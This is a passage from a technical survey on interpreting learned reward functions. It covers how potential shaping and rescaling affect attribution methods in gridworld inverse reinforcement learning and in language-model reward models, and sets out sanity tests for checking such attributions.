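With less data, the rewards looked simpler than they were. Preprocessing avoids this problem because it allows no margin of error, but for the same reason it leaves noise in the plots. Smoothing away the noise would make the rewards easier to read but would give up the guarantee.

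Simplicity can still be a useful guide when several rewards fit the data. In a second experiment, Shehab and colleagues looked for rewards that used as few features as possible. The resulting policies were close to optimal after changes to the gridworld, and better than those from two earlier methods. However, the true reward had only two features, so the preference for simplicity was correct by design.

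### Learning the shaping separately

Another approach is to separate the shaping from the reward during training. In AIRL, introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from an agent's, while the agent learns to fool it. The classifier gives a step the probability

exp(F) / (exp(F) + π(a | s))

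of coming from the expert, where π is the agent's policy and

F(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The network g is meant to learn the reward, and h is meant to learn the shaping. At the ideal end point, the agent behaves exactly like the expert and the classifier gives every step a probability of 1/2. F then equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the expert's advantage when entropy bonuses are included.

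If the true reward r depends only on the current state and each action has one possible outcome, this means that

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

where V is the expert's value function. We can rearrange this as

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s') − h(s')]

The left side does not depend on s', so V − h must be the same for every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if they can both follow the same state. If a chain of links connects every pair of states, V − h equals some constant k everywhere, and g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)k. The network g then equals the true reward up to a constant, and h contains all the shaping.

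*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this result requires g and the true reward to depend only on the state, transitions to be deterministic, the links to connect all the states, and training to reach the exact optimum. If g can also depend on the action, it can fit the advantage for any choice of h, so the shaping ambiguity returns. If transitions are random, h(s') depends on the next state that occurred, while the Bellman equation averages over all possible next states.

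The links can fail even in a simple gridworld. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard and the agent has to move one square horizontally or vertically at each step, it always lands on the opposite colour. No link connects the two colours, so g can be wrong by a different constant on each. Letting the agent stay where it is fixes this. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many environments have random transitions or lack the necessary links.

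Researchers disagree about why AIRL's rewards often transfer poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state example with random transitions where AIRL cannot recover the reward even though the links connect every state. They propose replacing the links with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments usually meet this condition, and attribute the poor transfer to unstable training instead. But both arguments for the rank condition assume what they need to prove, because they set the difference between the learned and true rewards to zero when solving the equations.

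The experimental results are mixed too. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. Agents trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the original robot. But the state-only AIRL reward did badly in Gleave and colleagues' PointMaze tests, even in the original maze.

AIRL is still useful for attribution because g and F differ only by shaping. Under the usual conditions on h, they are equivalent and so have the same optimal policies, even if g has not recovered the true reward. A saliency map of g therefore leaves out the shaping in h. Any shaping left inside g would still appear, but we could try to remove it by preprocessing g first.

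### Designing a readable reward

When people already know the true reward, they can design a readable version before training the agent. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) look for rewards that are nonzero in only a few states but still help the agent learn quickly. These aims conflict. Shaping with the optimal value function makes learning easy because the best action gets the highest immediate reward, but it gives most states a nonzero reward.

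The EXPRD method starts with the true reward and its optimal policies. It measures how much better the best actions are than the others when the agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and combines the results for several such limits. It then adds rewarded states one at a time, choosing the state that most improves this combined measure. At every stage, any policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original.

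In a gridworld with four rooms, hand-placed rewards in five states led the agent to a suboptimal policy. EXPRD corrected this using the same five states. In another task, the agent had to collect a key before going to the goal. It failed to learn from the original reward but succeeded with EXPRD's version, which gave a large reward for picking up the key.

EXPRD could in principle simplify a learned reward for inspection, but its guarantee is weaker than equivalence. The new reward may rank suboptimal policies differently, and some policies that were optimal before may no longer be optimal. The method also needs the environment's transition probabilities, so the result could be misleading if the environment changes.

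Later work has focused more on training agents than on inspecting learned rewards. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) updates the reward as the agent learns and allows other readable structures, such as trees. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) continues this approach and points out that shaping with an informative potential does not by itself produce a reward with the required structure.

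## Attribution for language-model reward models

A language-model reward model usually gives a single score, r(x, y), to a complete response y to a prompt x, with no intermediate rewards. Potential shaping changes the return of every trajectory from the same starting state by the same amount. Here the starting state is the prompt, so shaping amounts to the prompt shift, which adds to the score a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt.

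### What each use of the score ignores

Most of these models learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices people made. A prompt shift adds c(x) to both scores and cancels in the difference, so it doesn't affect this loss. It does affect the loss of a model that learns to predict numerical ratings, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note in *Poolwise* (2026), because that loss penalises scores far from the ratings.

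Developers then use the score to train a language model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model π_base. The objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy π differs from π_base, and the KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use the known solution:

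π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A prompt shift multiplies Z(x) and every response's exp(r/β) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. The reward and β appear only as the ratio r/β, so β acts like the temperature of an entropy-regularised agent.

Suppose the starting model writes response A with probability 20% and response B with probability 80%, their scores are 3 and 1, and β is 1. The best policy then writes A with probability 65%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this probability, while halving both scores or doubling β lowers it to 40%.

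Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, ignores more. It samples several responses to each prompt and converts their scores into advantages. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, give the formula as

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean of a prompt's scores and dividing by their standard deviation turns 1, 3 and 5 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and does the same to 17, 37 and 57. Replacing r with a(x)r + c(x) therefore makes no difference as long as a(x) is positive, even if a(x) varies between prompts. Rescaling also no longer acts like a change in β, as long as the KL penalty is added after normalisation. Very small scores are a slight exception, because software often adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

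Best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so applying a strictly increasing function to them, such as cubing, doesn't change the choice.

Filtering a dataset is different because it applies one cut-off to responses to different prompts. A prompt shift can move all the responses to one prompt above or below that cut-off.

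| Use of the score | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry training | Adding c(x) |
| Finding the best policy with a fixed KL coefficient | Adding c(x) |
| Finding the best policy when β changes in proportion to the reward | Adding c(x), positive rescaling |
| GRPO advantages | Multiplying by a positive a(x), adding c(x) |
| Best-of-n | Any strictly increasing function, which can differ between prompts |
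| Selecting responses across prompts | The same strictly increasing function for all prompts |

### Response tokens and prompt tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Since c(x) doesn't depend on the response, a prompt shift doesn't change the gradient over the response tokens. It does add ∇c(x) to the gradient over the prompt tokens, and ∇c(x) can be anything. A saliency map could therefore highlight any word in the prompt, even one that has no effect on which response the model prefers.

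Contrasts between responses remove this problem. Suppose a prompt contains the word "briefly", and we measure how much each score changes when we delete it:

| | Short answer | Long answer | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with "briefly" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Score without "briefly" | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Effect of the word | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Effect if a prompt shift adds 10 when the word is present | 12 | 8 | 4 |

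After the shift, "briefly" seems to help the long answer, but it still changes the gap by 4 in favour of the short one. The same holds for gradients, because c(x) cancels in r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) and so does not affect the gradient of that difference with respect to the prompt.

The attribution depends on which alternative response we compare against. To avoid relying on one arbitrary response, we can subtract the average score of several responses sampled from a fixed reference model. In reinforcement learning terms, the attribution then explains the response's advantage under the reference model.

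For GRPO, invariance also requires dividing the attribution by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. Otherwise, a word that changes the gap by 4 would seem equally important whether the scores for that prompt usually differ by 1 or by 20. For best-of-n, we could count how often deleting a word changes the winning response. These adjustments follow from the definitions and appear to be untested.

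### The log-probability form

A canonical form also removes the prompt shift. Xu and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a prompt shift, and prove that every such class contains a reward that is the logarithm of a probability:

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − log Σ exp(r(x, z))

The sum runs over all possible responses z. Adding c(x) to every score also adds c(x) to the logarithm, so the two cancel. If A and B are the only possible responses, their scores of 3 and 1 become −0.13 and −2.13, the logarithms of 88% and 12%.

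The log-probability form is not linear in the scores. Doubling the original scores gives −0.02 and −4.02, whereas doubling the original log-probabilities would give −0.25 and −4.25. Dividing by the size of the canonical form therefore does not remove rescaling. For a policy with a KL penalty, we can apply the formula to r/β, since the policy depends on r and β only through this ratio.

A real prompt has too many possible responses to sum over. Xu and colleagues avoid the sum by training a reward model whose scores already have the right form. The reward model is itself a language model, and its score for a response is the log-probability it assigns to that response. For an existing reward model, subtracting the average score of sampled responses is more practical. This method is linear in the reward, but its result depends on the reference model that generated the samples.

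### How much scores vary between prompts

Prompt shifts can matter in practice because reward models give different average scores to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings it was −0.01, which is zero apart from estimation error.

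Prompt length may account for some of this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts at the median length, responses to the longer prompts got lower average scores from all 17 models they checked, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings showed no clear difference between the two groups. A saliency map of a raw score could therefore highlight whatever makes a prompt long.

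However, the between-prompt share is not an estimate of c(x). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, which makes c(x) the same for every response, and the scores still clustered considerably by original prompt. The remaining clustering must come from the responses, which tend to be similar when they answer the same question.

The rule that response tokens are safe has exceptions. Suppose a reward model adds 5 to any response about medicine. If every response to a medical question is about medicine, the 5 points never affect which response scores higher, but a saliency map still highlights the medical words. The bonus is not strictly a prompt shift, because an off-topic response would not get it, but it has the same effect as one for the responses that a language model is likely to write. Contrasts between realistic responses are therefore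 useful for response tokens too.

Variation between prompts can also be useful. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which average ratings do differ between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

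They also trained reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average score. Without the target, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.118 points lower. An attribution for a reward model that filters data should therefore keep the prompt shift.

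### Credit for single tokens

Writing a response is also a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far (the prefix), and the action is the next token. The reward is zero for every token except the last, where it is r(x, y). Many researchers want to spread this reward over the tokens to explain the score and to make training easier.

Potential shaping gives one way to do this. Without discounting, each token receives

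Φ(prefix including the token) − Φ(prefix before the token)

and the last token also receives r(x, y). Φ must be zero once the response is complete. The credits then add up to r(x, y) − Φ(x), so shaping over prefixes amounts to a prompt shift.

The log-probability form is an example. Let Φ of an unfinished prefix be the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all responses that begin with it. Suppose the only possible responses are AA, AB, BA and BB, with exp(r) equal to 6, 2, 1 and 1. The total is 10, of which 8 comes from responses that begin with A. In AA, the first token's credit is log(8/10) = −0.22 and the second's is log(6/8) = −0.29. They add up to −0.51, which is r̂ for the whole response. A prompt shift multiplies all four values of exp(r) by the same number, so the credits don't change.

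These credits are the token rewards in GenARM. In one illustration, a model trained on harmlessness data gives high credit to "respect" and "kind", and low credit to "ignore" and "cruel". Each credit depends only on the token and what came before it, as potential shaping requires.

### Whether additive attributions are potential shaping

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* claims that any additive attribution gives potential-based token rewards, so training on them preserves the optimal policy. But methods such as Shapley values compute token scores from the finished response, so the potential at a given prefix, which is the running total of those scores, can depend on later tokens.

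In the paper's example, the response "I like apples" has a reward of 2.1, and the paper lists a reward for each way of masking its words. The words' Shapley values are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, so the running total after "I like" is 0.93. If the response had ended there, and a missing word had the same effect as a masked one, the total would be 0.90. The running total, which is the supposed potential, therefore differs for the same prefix, so it is not a function of the state and the theorem on potential shaping does not apply.

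The conclusion can still hold for another reason. If the scores are exactly additive, they sum to r(x, y) − b, where b is the reward with every response token masked. Suppose training gives each token w₁ times its score and gives the last token an extra w₂r(x, y). Without discounting, the return is

(w₁ + w₂)r(x, y) − w₁b

If w₁ + w₂ is positive and b is the same for every response to a prompt, the new reward is a positive affine function of the original and ranks each prompt's responses in the same order. If the weights also add up to 1, the two rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the best policy with a KL penalty is the same too.

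Both conditions can fail. The scores from LIME, which the paper also uses, come from an approximate fit and need not add up exactly. The baseline b can vary because a fully masked long response contains more masks than a fully masked short one. If the reward model's score depends on the number of masks, the new reward favours some lengths over others. Discounting also breaks the argument, since the return then depends on where in the response the attribution places the credit.

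The paper's experiments use a different formula, which avoids these two problems. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then multiplies each weight by r(x, y). The credits therefore add up to r(x, y) even if the attribution is wrong. If the rest of the reward goes only to the last token, and w₁ + w₂ = 1, the return does not change.

A prompt shift still changes the token credits. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a reward of 2, the two tokens receive credits of 1.4 and 0.6. Subtracting 4 from the reward of every response to the prompt makes this reward −2 and the credits −1.4 and −0.6. The token that received the most credit now receives the largest penalty, although the ranking of responses has not changed.

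In the experiments, GPT-4 judged language models trained on helpfulness data against their starting model on AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions. The model trained with the ordinary reward won 48.7% of comparisons, while six versions trained with token rewards and automatically tuned weights won between 51.0% and 57.6%. This suggests that spreading the reward across tokens can help training. It is weaker evidence that the token scores explain the reward model, since even a poor explanation may give the learning algorithm more frequent feedback.

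### Training-free token rewards

The method of Wu and colleagues, Process-to-Token (P2T), extracts token rewards from an existing process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. They define a token's influence as the change in the step's reward when a neutral "null" token takes its place. Testing every token this way would require a separate run of the reward model for each one, so they approximate the influence by

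∇R · (e − e₀)

where ∇R is the gradient of the reward over the token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network. The vectors e and e₀ are the embeddings of the actual token and the null token. One forward and one backward pass give the influence of every token.

A prompt shift doesn't affect these influences, but it does affect the token rewards that P2T computes from them. For a step with reward R, each token receives

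R(1 + ηw)

where w is the absolute value of the token's influence divided by the total for the step, and η is 0.5 by default. If a step has a reward of 0.4 and two tokens with influences of 0.3 and −0.1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the token rewards are 0.55 and 0.45. These add up to 1, not 0.4.

In general, the rewards for a step of N tokens add up to R(N + η), so a long correct step earns more than a short one with the same score. Neither potential shaping nor the affine argument guarantees that the best policy is unchanged. P2T also adds the token rewards after GRPO has normalised the final-answer reward, so the scale of the token rewards matters. Adding a constant to R matters too, but the zero point is less arbitrary than in a Bradley-Terry model because process reward models learn whether steps are correct.

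Wu and colleagues used P2T to train language models on maths problems, and it outperformed GRPO in all 40 combinations of model setting and benchmark. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| Final answer and the same step reward for every token | 50.6% |
| P2T | 53.8% |
| P2T, with the sign of each influence | 52.6% |
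| P2T, with a vector of zeros as the null token | 51.4% |
| P2T, with the end-of-turn marker as the null token | 50.3% |

The token weights account for 3.2 of the 5.8 percentage points that P2T adds to GRPO. The choice of null token can matter even more. The default is the padding token, which almost never appears inside a response. Replacing it with the end-of-turn marker lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, and P2T then does no better than giving every token in a step the same reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn marker is a poor neutral baseline because it is closely tied to whether a response is complete, which affects the reward model's judgement.

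The signed version did worse than the default, which ignores whether a token raised or lowered the reward. Good training results therefore don't show that the attribution correctly separates helpful tokens from harmful ones.

### Attribution inside the network

Researchers can also attribute the score to parts of the reward model. The final layer is usually a linear head, which computes

r = w · h + b

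where h is the network's internal vector at the last token. This vector is the sum of an initial embedding and the outputs of all the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Multiplying each output by w splits the score into contributions that add up exactly, apart from complications due to a final normalisation step. The reward-lens library from Nadaf computes these contributions. It also projects the partial sum after each layer onto w to show how the score develops.

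Contributions to a single score include any shift that depends only on the prompt, because the same layers compute the shift and the rest of the score. The library therefore also reports differentials, which subtract the contributions for a rejected response from those for the preferred response to the same prompt. The shift cancels in the total differential. But two equivalent models can compute the same score difference in different ways, so the differential for a single layer can differ between them. It therefore explains a particular network rather than the whole equivalence class.

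Reward differentials still depend on the reward model's scale. Nadaf tested two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of responses each. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork, depending on the type of prompt, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, about two orders of magnitude smaller.

Differences in scale can make two reward models look more different than they are. In one test, Nadaf added a direction associated with helpfulness to the internal vector. Each unit raised Skywork's score by 0.847 and ArmoRM's by only 0.0079. Dividing these by each model's average score gap on helpfulness pairs (6.4 and 0.08) gives 0.13 and 0.10, so most of the hundredfold difference was due to scale.

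### The gap between attribution and patching

A layer's contribution is not enough to predict how the score would change if the layer's output changed, because later layers also depend on that output. Activation patching measures this effect directly. It runs the network on one response, replaces one layer's output with the same layer's output from another response, and records the change in score.

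Nadaf compared the two methods on 64 attention and MLP layers in each model. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between the size of each layer's contribution and the size of its patching effect. A correlation of 1 would mean the two methods rank the layers in the same order.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
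| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

Attribution did not predict the patching effects in either model. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP layers had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09).

Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the means in the table are averages over three pairs. A likely reason for the small sample is that patching every layer takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution. The results show that the two methods can disagree badly, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often they do.

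Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since the network can compensate for a change to a late layer, while everything downstream depends on the early ones. This explains the large effects of early layers well, but it is less convincing for the last MLP layer, because no later layer can compensate for it. That layer may contribute almost equally to both responses, so that swapping its output makes little difference. Or the two responses may have different lengths, so that their last tokens do not line up in the swap.

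Removing prompt shifts and rescaling would not close this gap, because an attribution can be unaffected by every harmless change to the score and still misdescribe how the network computes it.

### Features, rankings and rewrites

Layers are hard to interpret because each does many things at once. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model, SARM, from smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which have a recognisable meaning. SARM's score is

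r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the largest version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for the best conventional model of about 8 billion parameters in their comparison, so the readable features did not come at the expense of accuracy.

SARM is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so a feature that is equally active in both responses has no effect on the preference between them. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. If it is active in every answer to a maths question, right or wrong, most of its contribution is in effect a prompt shift. To measure how much a feature affects the preference between two responses, we should multiply its weight wᵢ by the difference in its activation between them.

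Zhang and colleagues use such differences to find a safety feature by comparing its activations in chosen and rejected responses. Changing the feature's weight raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and left other scores largely unchanged, including those of rejected responses to the same prompts. The edit therefore did more than shift all scores for a given prompt by the same amount.

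Keeping the prompt fixed is another way to avoid the problem. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, which held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens each, as the answer. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, but the researchers compared the models by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of each model's scores.

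The rankings differed considerably. One model ranked words such as "love" and "wonder" highly, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. Both ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training models to be harmless.

Some of their other results depend on more than the order of the scores. In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Adding a constant to the scores or rescaling them would not change this, but applying a curved increasing function could reverse it. The result therefore matters for training with a KL penalty, but not for best-of-n.

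Whole responses need other methods because there are too many to score. A contrastive explanation is made by editing one of two responses and checking whether the reward model's preference flips. Applying any increasing function to the scores for that prompt doesn't affect whether the preference flips. The change in the gap between the two scores is less robust because it depends on the scale of the scores.

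Rewrite-based causal estimates measure how an attribute, such as length or politeness, affects a reward model's score. A language model rewrites many responses to change only that attribute, and the estimate is the average change in score. Prompt shifts cancel because both versions answer the same prompt. For GRPO, we should divide each change by the standard deviation of scores for its prompt before averaging. Otherwise, prompts with widely spread scores dominate the estimate.

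Rewriting can also change the style or fix mistakes. Comparing two rewrites, one with the attribute and one without, should cancel some of these side effects, because both texts were rewritten the same way. Nadaf's library includes paired tests of this kind, and they suggest that Skywork penalises confident language while ArmoRM rewards it. But that comparison uses only two pairs of texts, and Nadaf recommends that users supply larger sets.

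The table compares these methods. "Up to scale" means that the whole set of scores may be multiplied by one positive number.

| Method | Prompt shift | Positive rescaling | Increasing function for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient over response tokens | Ignores | Up to scale | Up to scale, for one response |
| Gradient over prompt tokens | Affected | Up to scale | Affected |
| Layer or feature contributions to one score | Affected | Up to scale | Affected |
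| Total difference between two responses | Ignores | Up to scale | Keeps only the sign |
| Ranking of responses to one prompt | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Whether an edit flips a preference | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Average effect of a rewrite | Ignores | Up to scale | Affected |

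## Checking an attribution and recognising its failures

An attribution that is unaffected by shaping and rescaling in theory can still change with them in practice, because it is computed from sampled averages or imperfect value networks. An attribution can also be exactly unaffected by them and still be useless. Nobody appears to have published a test protocol for attributions of reward functions, so the one below adapts checks from work on classifiers.

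| Test | What to compute | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Random shaping and scale | Scores for R and for several copies λR + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | The scores differ by more than they do between repeated runs on R |
| Planted edit | Scores before and after an edit that makes a different policy optimal | The edited feature's score does not rise |
| Changed settings | Feature rankings under other canonical forms and coverage distributions | A top feature falls down the ranking under a reasonable alternative |
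| Random weights | Scores for the trained network and for several random ones | The trained network's scores look like the random networks' scores |
| Removal and retraining | Returns of agents trained on a reward without the top feature | The loss is no bigger than after removing a random feature |

### Random shaping and scale

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of this kind on a classifier's inputs. They added a constant to every pixel in a set of images of handwritten digits and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it, so the predictions stayed the same. Gradient maps did not change, but maps of the gradient times the input did. Integrated gradients failed the test with a baseline of zeros, because zero no longer meant black, but passed with a black image as the baseline. When the researchers added a checked pattern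 instead of a constant, the black baseline failed too.

Passing a test with only one kind of potential is equally weak evidence that an attribution ignores shaping. Suppose an attribution subtracts the average gradient map from every map. It passes with a linear potential, which adds the same image to every next-state map, because the subtraction removes that image. It fails with a nonlinear potential, which adds a different image to each map. The test should include both kinds, as well as an estimated value function, since learned rewards may contain one.

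Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn the idea into a score. They change an input in ways that don't affect the model's prediction, such as shifting a heartbeat recording in time, and average the similarity between the explanations before and after. The same formula works for an attribution A of a reward:

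average similarity between A(λR + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)) and A(R)

where the average is over random choices of λ and Φ. The potentials must be zero at terminal states, and they must be large enough to matter. In the three-feature example, take the unshaped reward x₁(s') + 0.5x₃(s') and add shaping with Φ = 0.1x₂. The raw next-state gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the original, which looks like a pass. With Φ = 5x₂, the similarity is 0.24. Running the raw gradient through the test is a useful control, because if it passes, the potentials are too small.

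Cosine similarity ignores the scale of the scores, so it cannot show whether the attribution has removed rescaling. It can also be high for maps that highlight different places. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, one type of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original map after the researchers randomised the network's weights, but the overlap between the top 10% of image patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. It is safer to compare the scores themselves, their ranking and the overlap between the top features.

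Estimation noise can look like a failure. In the Reacher task, for example, a shaped copy of a reward appeared to be far from the original. Running the attribution several times on the same reward shows how much variation to expect.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also repair failed explanations by averaging them over all the harmless changes. This works when the changes form a finite group, but there are infinitely many potentials. If we average raw gradient maps over random potentials that are as likely to be positive as negative, the added terms cancel, leaving the gradient of R, including any shaping that R already contained.

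They also trained a network whose predictions stayed almost the same when images were rotated or reflected, but whose gradients did not behave consistently. Canonical forms that rely on learned value functions may have the same problem, because a small error can have a large gradient. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. The test should therefore compare the attribution maps, even if the canonical rewards are nearly identical.

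### Why a blank map passes

An attribution that gives every feature a score of zero passes the shaping test perfectly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the same point about explanations that should not change when the input changes slightly. The best explanation by that measure alone is a constant, which says nothing about the model. They therefore add a second measure, infidelity:

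average of (I · A − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

Here I is a change to the input x, and F is the model's output. I · A is the change in output that the attribution A predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change.

Infidelity computed on the raw reward gives the wrong map the lower error. In the carpet example, the delivery robot earns 4.2 + 3.6c for reaching the lobby, where c is the brightness of the carpet. If we lower c by 0.5, the reward falls by 1.8. The raw gradient of 3.6 predicts this exactly, while an attribution that correctly ignores the carpet has a squared error of 3.24. If we compute infidelity on the return instead, which doesn't depend on c, the two errors swap. Infidelity is therefore a fair check here only when computed on the return or the canonical reward. A blank map then fails unless the reward is pure shaping.

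*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity and two other common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin et al. argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which comparisons count, and that people have to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. For a reward function, that purpose is usually to learn what the reward would make an agent do.

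### Planting an edit

The most direct way to check that an attribution can detect a feature is to make the reward depend on that feature. Setting out from the depot gives the robot a return of 11, and parking gives it 6. If we subtract 6 from the delivery reward whenever the carpet is dark, setting out returns 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 on those days, so parking becomes the better choice. The carpet's score should then rise clearly.

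A decoy makes the test stricter. Adding a potential of 100c in the lobby changes individual rewards by up to 100, far more than the planted edit, but does not affect which policy is better. If an attribution method picks out the decoy and misses the edit, it is measuring the size of the change in reward.

An edit can change the optimal policy and still deserve a low score. If two destinations earn 1 and 0.99 per step, raising the second by 0.02 sends the agent there, but the agent loses only 0.01 per step under the original reward, so a global score should barely change. It is more informative to plant edits that cause different amounts of regret and record the smallest amount that the attribution reliably detects. Some edits should affect rarely visited states, as the Mirage reward in PointMaze does, because those edits are the easiest to miss.

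*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) does something similar for classifiers. It uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so the correct map is known in advance. A similar test for rewards could start with the hand-written set that Skalse and colleagues used in Reacher. The shaped copy should have the same scores as the original. For the reward with a second, less important target, the attribution should show both targets and score the original one higher. Negating the reward should reverse the sign of every signed score.

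### Changing the settings

It also helps to know how much the scores depend on the canonical form and the coverage distribution. In the three-feature example, where each feature equals 1 in half of the states, masking x₁ gave an EPIC distance of 0.53 and masking x₃ gave 0.23. If x₁ equals 1 in only 1% of states, the distances become 0.19 and 0.56, so the ranking reverses even though the reward function is the same.

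This reversal is correct, because x₁ accounts for less of the variation in reward under the new distribution. Reporting that x₃ matters more without naming the distribution would be an error. A simple summary is the rank correlation between the feature scores under each pair of settings, and a list of the features that stay near the top in every setting.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compares a trained network's saliency maps with those of an untrained network of the same design. Some widely used methods gave similar maps for both, and their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. A second version of the test uses a network trained on shuffled labels. For a reward model, we could shuffle which response or trajectory people preferred.

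Later work has made the results of the randomisation test harder to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that pure noise scores very well on the usual similarity measure, because a noisy map never resembles another map. It also shows that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers ignore a lake in the background, the whole network still ignores it, and a good map should not change there. Guided backpropagation does poorly on the randomisation test, but it predicted the effect of hiding parts of an image better than plain gradients did.

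*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, avoids some of these problems. It randomises all the weights at once, using five different seeds, and compares the random networks' maps with the trained network's maps and with one another. Comparing the random networks with one another shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and the input alone. Their maps were always more similar to each other than to the trained network's maps.

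If an attribution is based on a canonical form that uses a learned value function, we have to train a new value function for the randomised reward. Otherwise, the old value function's gradient stays in the map, and the attribution may seem to fail for that reason alone.

The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. This seems right, because a noisy attribution can pass them but will probably fail to find a planted edit.

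### Removing the top feature and retraining

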